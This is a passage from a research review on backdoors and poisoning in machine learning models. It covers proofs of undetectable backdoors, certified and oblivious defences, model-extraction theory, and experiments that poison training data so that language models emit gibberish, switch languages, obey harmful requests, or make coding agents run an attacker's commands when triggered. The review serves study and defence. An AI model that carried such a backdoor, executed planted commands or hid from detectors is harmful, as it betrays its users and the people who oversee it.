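Other staff estimates are similarly rough. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 100 full-time equivalents work on safeguards that operate while a model runs, such as filters that block prompt injection and other harmful inputs. That is about twice Chaver's figure for all five infrastructure problems. The reviewers say in an accompanying post, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* (2025), that they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. More careful counting could easily eliminate a twofold difference between such rough estimates.

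A follow-up to Chaver's shortlist, *Key Problems in AI Infrastructure*, shows that whether a topic looks neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. It lists protection against tampering with models among the problems that have few experts, but describes academic research on creating and detecting backdoors as popular, encouraged by TrojAI, a programme run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Policymakers in Washington pay the issue little attention, and the article identifies a need for people with experience of securing sensitive development environments and dealing with malicious insiders. One project it suggests is identifying the traces left by poisoning during post-training. A researcher who read only that backdoors were neglected might instead build another detector, although many researchers already work on detection.

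### Asking practitioners

Interviews and surveys since at least 2020 have found that many people who build and defend machine learning systems know little about attacks on them, which may limit how well they can identify problems that research has missed. Kumar and colleagues spoke to 28 organisations in 2020. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most of the participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and that their main worry was poisoning. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of threats to security and privacy, because getting the system to work came first. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues concluded that most developers they interviewed didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, although a third felt insecure about it. The general response was "Why do so?" when Grosse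 and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures that year.

Some of this inattention is surely due to ignorance, but practitioners may also have good reasons for it. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritise inputs designed to fool its models when so many more common attacks already got past its detectors. A busy security team that ignores a rare and expensive attack may be making the right decision. To show that practitioners give a threat too little attention, one would also need to know how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

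*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), one of the newer interview studies, relates professionals' concerns to their backgrounds in security, machine learning or privacy. Two of its hypotheses are that background influences concern about attacks, and that time, money and ethics affect whether organisations adopt protections. Separating practitioners by background is useful because an average over all of them could hide a large difference between, say, security staff and data scientists.

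*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who monitor organisations for attacks and may use language models in that work. The interviewers first let participants describe the difficulties they had noticed themselves. They then presented five risks specific to language models, including invented information and gradual loss of performance, which they had selected with the help of two senior AI researchers. This order is a good idea because many people will agree that a threat sounds worrying if the interviewer describes it first, and their answers will reveal little about what they think about at work. But the researchers' choice of risks still shapes the second half of the interview.

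Samples can be very small. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), seven members of one company's development team judged three methods for identifying threats to systems that include generative AI. They rated, among other things, whether a method had revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. Such ratings can help a company choose a method, but they can't show how common a problem is. Even if seven developers were chosen at random and none reported a certain difficulty, up to about 35 per cent of all developers could still have it (at 95 per cent confidence). Seven colleagues who work on the same product represent other developers less well than a random sample would.

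### Research and practice

The research may be partly responsible for practitioners' indifference. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, 63 per cent used image data and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real machine learning system. More than a quarter did not mention economic considerations, although cost largely determines what attackers attempt and what defenders try to prevent.

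The title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues refers to computing gradients, a technique used in many academic attacks. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would change a model's output, so an attacker who can calculate it knows which changes will do most to fool the model. The team, which included staff of Meta and the security company Norton, examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector. They found simple tricks that the attackers had probably devised without using gradients.

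They also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and made their final submission on day 42. A lone competitor who came third used 608 queries but was done by day 12. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took a little over half the effort of the lone competitor's. It probably took much more human time, though the winners spent some of those weeks watching what their rivals did.

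Apruzzese and colleagues recommend threat models that cover a whole system, cost estimates for attackers and defenders that include human effort, closer collaboration with companies, and a culture in which researchers can publish their code without fear of blame for mistakes. These suggestions also make sense for research on poisoning and model copying, but the examples behind them all involve getting a malicious input past a finished model, so they don't show that poisoning is rare.

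The evidence from practice also has a built-in bias, because a phishing page that gets through eventually reaches a victim who may complain, while a successful backdoor might never be noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their paper, where they call for better forensic methods and write that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!"

### Where the measures agree

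Agreement is strongest on the engineering that protects models and the systems around them. Specialists in the 2025 survey rated weight security, supply chain integrity and confidential computing at 4.5 or higher for importance, and Chaver found few people working on infrastructure security with extreme risks in mind. The low tractability ratings suggest that this may be because the work is slow and expensive, and a grant of ordinary size pays for little of it. The two measures are not fully independent, though, since the same small community of think tanks and security companies appears in both. Counting the engineers inside large companies, whose number is unknown, could also change the conclusion.

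Security conferences appear to publish two or three attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang found this using one method and Apruzzese and colleagues using another, even if some of the same papers appear in both counts.

The measures conflict on how neglected poisoning research is as a whole. The survey ranked it in the middle, and backdoors are a popular academic topic, but perhaps only 30 to 50 people work on protecting training data with extreme risks in mind. The case for neglect is strongest for the narrower problem of securing and investigating real training pipelines, which outsiders have little access to and companies publish little about.

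The data on neglect are weakest for extraction by query. Three or four specialists gave a low score to a broader area that includes it, the surveys of model stealing mostly count papers about older kinds of model, and Chaver defines the confidentiality problem as the theft of weights and algorithms. No one has published an estimate of how many people work on preventing unauthorised distillation. Such people would most likely work at the companies with the most to lose from it, which are also the least likely to disclose that they employ them.

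## What has been proved about hidden backdoors, certified defences and copying

Counts of papers and people only show where effort goes. A mathematical proof can sometimes show whether a problem has a solution, because it covers every attack or defence of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet. The proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and language models rarely meet them exactly.

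### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied the case where a customer pays someone else to train a model. In their example, a bank outsources a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest trainer can use a secret key to alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it, and can sell this service to applicants.

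Suppose a coin toss decides whether the bank receives an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient test can tell which model the bank received noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the black-box version of this definition, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version the tester sees the whole model, including its weights.

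The black-box theorem applies to any model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so a tester without the key cannot find any input on which the altered model and the original disagree. If the tester's best strategy were to guess a 128-bit secret, a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would give about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Seeing existing triggers doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one.

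Somebody who read the model's code might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. Their white-box theorem addresses that weakness, but only for some simple networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer runs the correct algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers contain a pattern that someone with the key can use but that looks like ordinary noise to everyone else.

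An inspector has all the information needed to find the backdoor's pattern, but finding it would take too much computation. Anyone with an efficient test for the pattern could use it to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one kind of neural network, that problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For another, it is finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in an otherwise random graph.

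Auditing the training doesn't necessarily help either. Even if the trainer proved that the right program ran on the right data, the model could still contain the backdoor unless someone also verified how the random numbers were generated. The bank could supply the random numbers itself. That works if it is only renting computers, but not if it hired the trainer for their expertise and lets them choose the method.

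The threat model is realistic, since many developers build on models that other companies trained, but the networks studied are much less realistic. Training a language model adjusts the weights in all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a pattern in the starting weights would survive such training. They do prove that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, by converting a network into one that behaves identically but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a model would presumably notice that it was not changing.

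Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore too broad for language models. The black-box theorem rules out certifying a model like Wren by testing its answers. It is not yet known whether someone could find a backdoor by examining Wren's weights, and practical detectors may catch the cruder backdoors that people actually plant.

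### The lattice results of 2026

A fast way to solve the lattice problem would undermine one of the white-box proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had discovered a quantum algorithm for some related problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two problems about structured lattices, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm seems too slow to use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, emphasised that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

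The backdoor proof uses arbitrary lattices, which need not have the algebraic structure that the new algorithm exploits. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographers' group CIRG, Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG also says that other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind those systems. CIRG was assessing encryption, but the backdoor proof depends on the same kind of lattice.

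The black-box theorem doesn't need lattices at all. It needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner of a model may be able to get rid of a backdoor that nobody can find. One way, included in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This protects against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes larger changes.

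In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious approach, which is to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The approach builds on a 1980s method for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user who wants x + y picks a random number u, then uses the program to compute x + u and y − u and to add the two results. The chance that all three answers are correct is about 0.85³, or 61 per cent, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. After 101 rounds, the correct answer has a majority more than 99 per cent of the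 time.

A user can avoid setting off a backdoor by never submitting the input they want answered and instead working out the answer from the model's replies to other inputs. Each of those inputs looks like an ordinary random one, so it is very unlikely to set off the backdoor. This only works if the right answers to different inputs are related in a known way. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the method works when the right answers nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial, and for a broader class that includes shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the suspect model, so its developer cannot defeat the method by building the model differently.

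The assumption about the task is the weak point for language models, because no one knows how to work out the right reply to a suspicious email from the replies to a hundred random emails. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Another possibility is to leave the backdoor in place and catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

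1. The attacker chooses which inputs are common and an honest function that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function. It must answer the trigger differently from the honest function, but may differ from it on no more than a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

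The defender can examine the function in full. Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by relearning the function. The defender records its answers on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably misses all the altered ones. They learn a new function from those answers and check whether it agrees with the suspect function on the suspicious input. They then repeat this with fresh samples and take a vote. The defender's best possible confidence is about

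1 − constant × d × ε

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which they can assign every possible combination of answers. If d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the bound in the proof gives a confidence of about 98.5 per cent. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way, although harder to find by testing. But large neural networks are extremely flexible, and if d were 100 billion, the backdoor would have to be 100,000 times rarer to give the same confidence.

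Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Sometimes defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches any particular answer that is 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to sit at the end of a long path, so the defender only needs to check the length of the path an input takes.

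By contrast, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every possible network. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training produces only networks that are easier to defend.

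The attacker can choose the suspicious input but not the task in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper, and the task but not the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper. Someone who sells a backdoored coding assistant would normally pick the trigger, so the guarantees in Christiano and colleagues' paper may not apply to them.

### Attackers who can only supply data

All the attackers discussed so far control the training or the finished model. An outsider who can only contribute training examples is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker cannot plant a trigger rule that works reliably but is too hard for a defender to learn from examples.

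The proof works because a defender can learn any trigger rule that the poisoned model could learn, given as many labelled examples of the same kind. For instance, if 500 examples are enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 500 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers.

Kaneko also ran experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and measured attack success as the share of new trigger inputs for which a model's output exactly matched one fixed response. Attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

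The main difficulty is that the defender's 500 examples must include representative triggers, correctly labelled, and a company that doesn't know its model is poisoned has none. The theorem is therefore more useful to investigators after an incident than to someone screening a model before release. It also assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels, so it does not cover attackers who craft the inputs around a secret or write a backdoor directly into the weights.

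### Certified defence by partition

A certified defence guarantees, without having to identify any tampering, that a particular answer would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets this guarantee by splitting the training data into many groups, training a sub-model on each, and taking the most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only that example's content, so adding one cannot move the others.

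Inserting or removing an example affects one group, and so changes at most one vote. Suppose 60 of 100 sub-models vote for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for other animals. An attacker does best by turning "cat" votes into "dog" votes, each of which reduces the lead of 30 by two. After 14 changes, "cat" still leads by 46 to 44. A fifteenth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. So no 14 insertions or removals can alter the answer, whatever the examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as a removal plus an insertion, so the same vote is safe against seven alterations.

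The certificate can never exceed half the number of sub-models, so a strong one needs many of them. But each then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of images:

| Training images | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
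| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The method works well on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. On photographs, protecting against changes to 0.02 per cent of the data greatly reduces accuracy, and beyond some point adding sub-models reduces both accuracy and protection.

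This theorem requires only that training always give the same result on the same data, which is easy to arrange. It doesn't depend on unproven claims about hard problems or guesses about the attacker's method. The obstacle for language models is the number of sub-models needed. Experimenters have planted backdoors with a few hundred poisoned documents, so Wren's makers might want a certificate against 250 insertions. They would need a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 sub-models even if all of them agreed. If they split 11 trillion tokens evenly among 500 sub-models, each would get 22 billion. The total training bill might not rise much, but every sub-model would be far weaker than Wren, and the company would have to run all 500 to produce each answer.

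Two further problems are specific to text. Sub-models that write whole paragraphs will rarely write the same one, so they would have to vote on each word or on multiple-choice questions. An attacker can also cheaply publish thousands of pages, each of which counts as an insertion.

Certified defences have better prospects if part of the data is trustworthy. When the attacker can change only labels, every sub-model can learn from all the images, and only the labels need splitting. Levine and Feizi reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on the photographs this way with 1,000 sub-models, and certified half the test images against 392 changed labels. A company that trusted its pretrained model might be able to use a similar method on its much smaller post-training datasets, though it would still have to run many versions of the model.

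*Deep Partition Aggregation* covers poisoning in general. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee from voting also applies to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training data. Other variants let the groups overlap or draw them at random.

Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples for a task, no defence can protect a training set of N examples against more than about N/n poisoned ones. For instance, if that learner needed 5,000 examples to recognise a photograph, a set of 50,000 could withstand about ten poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the sub-models use the most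 efficient learner. Stronger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from less data.

### Watching for copiers

Companies that sell access to a model often look for suspicious patterns in customers' queries. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) casts doubt on this defence. It proves that, for some kinds of function, a learner can choose queries that teach her the function while an observer who sees them all learns nothing beyond what random queries would have shown. She disguises each query so that it looks random, and uses a secret to interpret the results. The work was also motivated by drug research, where a rival might be able to see a biologist's experiments.

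Some defences against model extraction judge customers only by the distribution of their queries. Ideally, such a defence would let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone from copying it. Karchmer proved in 2023 that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for every model that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, which means it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong.

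The theorem shows that normal-looking queries can be harmful, but it doesn't show that query monitoring fails for language models. Language models aren't small decision trees, and the disguised queries resemble random strings of bits, which would stand out among customers' questions about tax returns, for example.

Language models face a simpler threat, distillation, which requires no cryptography and can work with ordinary prompts and the answers to them. Covert learning matters only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples, because otherwise a copier doesn't need to choose queries cleverly. A rival who sends the same kinds of questions as everyone else gives a monitor little to go on except the number of questions, and can spread them over many accounts.

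Limiting the number of answers runs into a different theorem. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. It also derives a cap on the number of answers N that an owner can safely give to one attacker:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error that the owner wants to force on any copy, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is a constant. An owner who only wants to prevent copies with less than 1 per cent error can allow about 100 times as many answers as one who wants to prevent copies with less than 10 per cent error. For language models, the cap is more a warning than a usable limit. The owner must stay under it, but that may not be enough to prevent copying, because a copier who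 has a good pretrained model may need far fewer answers than the formula suggests.

*OML* also proves that a protected format exists if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. This kind of obfuscation makes some backdoors impossible to detect, but it could also help owners keep their models secret. The theorem does not show that running a large model in this format would be practical.

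Companies can also alter the answers or look for evidence of copying afterwards. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of defence: those that inspect queries, those that make answers less useful for training, and those that look for a hidden signal in a suspected copy. Karchmer's theorem covers only the first kind. *Model Privacy* (2025) gives a theory of the trade-off between protecting a model and giving useful answers, and finds that in some settings a company can hinder copying while keeping its service quality high. It assumes, among other things, that copiers and ordinary users send similar queries, which is a reasonable description of distillation. But people pay for a language model to get good answers, which are also what a copier wants to train on.

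## Experiments that poison training data

To find out how many bad examples an attacker needs, researchers poison a training set themselves, train a model on it and measure how often the resulting backdoor works. A theorem about poisoning can't give this number, though it can give the number of bad examples that a defence will withstand.

### From a share of the data to a number of documents

An early demonstration was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues first released in 2017. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), BadNets established that an attacker could distribute an image classifier containing a backdoor and trigger it once others were using the classifier.

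Researchers later moved to language models and often described the poison as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed percentage has to supply more documents as models grow. If each document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 260 billion tokens is about 155,000 documents. For the 11 trillion tokens that Wren might need, it is about 6.5 million. If attackers really needed a fixed share, size alone would make large models safer.

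Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They usually used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. For the largest model, this came to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every setting three times with different random choices, for a total of 72 models.

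The backdoor made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests isn't visible at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

For these 72 models, they compared perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, instead of calculating an attack success rate. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

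With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. With 100 documents, it failed. For the largest model, the poison was a tiny part of the data:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual 12 billion training tokens. The share differed about 22-fold, but the outcome was much the same.

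The experiment was fairly coarse, because Souly and colleagues tested no amounts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If one model had needed 110 documents and another 240, the results would not have shown the difference. The training curves partly make up for this. The poison was scattered through the training data, so the researchers could see when each backdoor began to work, and this happened after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every model size.

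They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The share of triggered outputs that switched language depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

In another, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and counted the share of triggered harmful requests that it obeyed. They fitted a formula to the results:

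success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero and n has less and less effect. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3 per cent) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03 per cent). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

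The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. As they lowered it, the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, filtering has to be very thorough. For example, if an attacker publishes 10,000 poisoned pages and 250 are enough, the developer's filter must catch more than 97.5 per cent of them. Under the older assumption, all 10,000 could have entered a dataset of 260 billion tokens without doing any harm. This calculation does not show whether an outsider can get that many pages into a real dataset.

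### From poisoned web text to a working agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data could make an agent run their commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the text.

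They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. The models first imitated examples of good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on 200 tasks that a program could mark.

Hu and colleagues tested the backdoor by giving each agent about 1,000 requests that contained the trigger, with 32 attempts at each. An attempt was a hit if the agent's reply contained the attacker's command. They did not run the commands, but another AI model checked a sample and judged that 98.5 per cent would have worked. In their headline figure, a request counts as a success if at least one of its 32 attempts was a hit.

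| Model size (weights) | Requests with at least one hit in 32 attempts (range over three training runs) | Single attempts that were hits (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |

The one-in-32 rule raises the figures a great deal. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be

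1 − (1 − p)^32

With p at 10.9 per cent, that would be 97.5 per cent. The middle model's actual figure was 51.9 per cent because some requests and some training runs produced many hits and others produced none.

Hu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to break into any one of thousands of machines. For an attacker with a single chance at a particular machine, the right-hand column is the relevant one, and the best average there is about one in two. The rule also makes the increase with model size look smaller. From the smallest model to the largest, success increased about sevenfold by the headline measure and about seventyfold by single attempts.

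The table shows the attack at its strongest, using a trigger that could turn up in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. With that one, the largest model produced a hit within 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of requests, and in 1.8 per cent of single attempts. They tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents, and with the less effective one, the first trigger worked within 32 attempts on only 3.2 per cent of requests. A real attacker might not know which trigger and writing method work best, though a defender can hardly rely on that.

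The control experiments are convincing. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the command. When the trigger was removed from the test tasks, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one, so a developer who checked only general ability would not notice the poisoning.

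The results at lower doses are much weaker than the paper's abstract might suggest. The abstract reports the 92 per cent figure alongside a success rate above zero when only 0.0005 per cent of the data is poisoned, but the low-dose result comes from the weaker trigger and a single training run. At that dose, the agent produced at least one hit in 32 attempts on 1.4 per cent of requests. The rate for single attempts was 0.07 per cent, or about 22 hits in 32,000. The agent produced none on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but few attackers would find it useful.

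### Why one effect was flat and the other rose

Both teams kept the amount of poison the same as their models grew. Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference, but Hu and colleagues found that it had a very large effect.

One difference between the experiments is whether larger models received more clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiment they did, so the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while their share fell. In Hu and colleagues' main runs, every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share were both fixed, and the results can't show which of them matters. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and extra clean text might dilute the poison. These two effects could have cancelled out in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but only the effect of model size could operate in Hu and colleagues' main runs.

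This can't be the whole explanation, because diluting the poisoned data with clean text seems to have little effect. When Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on up to four times as much clean text, the attack worked about as well.

Hu and colleagues also made some extra runs in which the clean data grew with the model, as in the earlier study. These three used 50,000 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger:

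| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Requests with at least one hit in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Success does not rise steadily with model size in this table. Each row is a single training run, and runs vary widely. With the same trigger and ten times as much poison, success in three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent. The table is therefore weak evidence for any trend, but it does count against Hu and colleagues' statement that success rose with model size in every configuration.

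The behaviours also differ. Once a model writes gibberish, its output can't get much worse, so a test based on gibberish leaves little room for larger models to do better. To run an attacker's command, the agent has to recognise the trigger in an unfamiliar request and reproduce the command accurately. Larger models may be better at this, as they are at most precise tasks.

The teams also measured success at different times. Souly and colleagues measured it straight after pretraining. At that point, Hu and colleagues' models had scored 8.0, 2.9 and 30.2 per cent, from smallest to largest, counting one hit in 32 as a success. After the first stage of post-training, the scores were 14.2, 55.9 and 92.0 per cent, and later stages changed them little. So the clear rise with size appeared only when the models learned to act as assistants. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better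 at carrying a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also learn the assistant's format better, and so get better at using anything they picked up in pretraining, including the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues' results also make it harder to assume that 250 documents are generally enough to plant a backdoor. None of their five runs with 250 documents produced a hit. This isn't a failed replication, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, giving a total of about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the earlier study. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. Those produced a hit on between 0 and 1.4 per cent of requests in 32 attempts, so about the same amount of poisoned text that reliably caused gibberish in the earlier study had almost no effect here.

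For a given behaviour and training method, the evidence suggests that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data. But the number needed for one behaviour does not reliably predict the number needed for another. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to plant the same backdoor in models of several sizes, once with a fixed amount of clean data and once with an amount that grows with model size, and measure success after every training stage. Each setting would need several runs. This would be expensive but feasible, since pretraining one of Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight models took 16 high-end processors four and a half days.

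### Poisoned coding agents

An attacker could also fine-tune a model and offer it for download. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote the post, fine-tuned two downloadable models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus some poisoned ones. They tested three harmful actions, which attacked the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the user's machine.

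They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the action and it had the intended effect. On tasks similar to the training data, this happened in 86 to 100 per cent of trials at the two higher doses they studied most closely. Five unfamiliar software projects were a harder test:

| Poisoned tasks per 100 clean tasks | Approximate number of poisoned tasks | Average success on unfamiliar projects |
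|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Up to 240 | 0% |
| 25 | 600 | 33–63% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 84–95% |

The first row covers one of the three harmful actions, and the other rows cover all three. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during fine-tuning with a few dozen examples, so this backdoor seems to have been much harder to plant. Syros and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. They also found no consistent advantage for the larger model, although the models, at 4 and 9 billion weights, are not very different in size.

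This attacker can use a high dose because they fine-tune the model themselves and can poison as much of the data as they like. Getting people to use the result is harder, because fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary work. The smaller one's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent. Syros and colleagues then trained the models further by trial and error on coding tasks, which raised the smaller one's score to 35.6 per cent, above the original.

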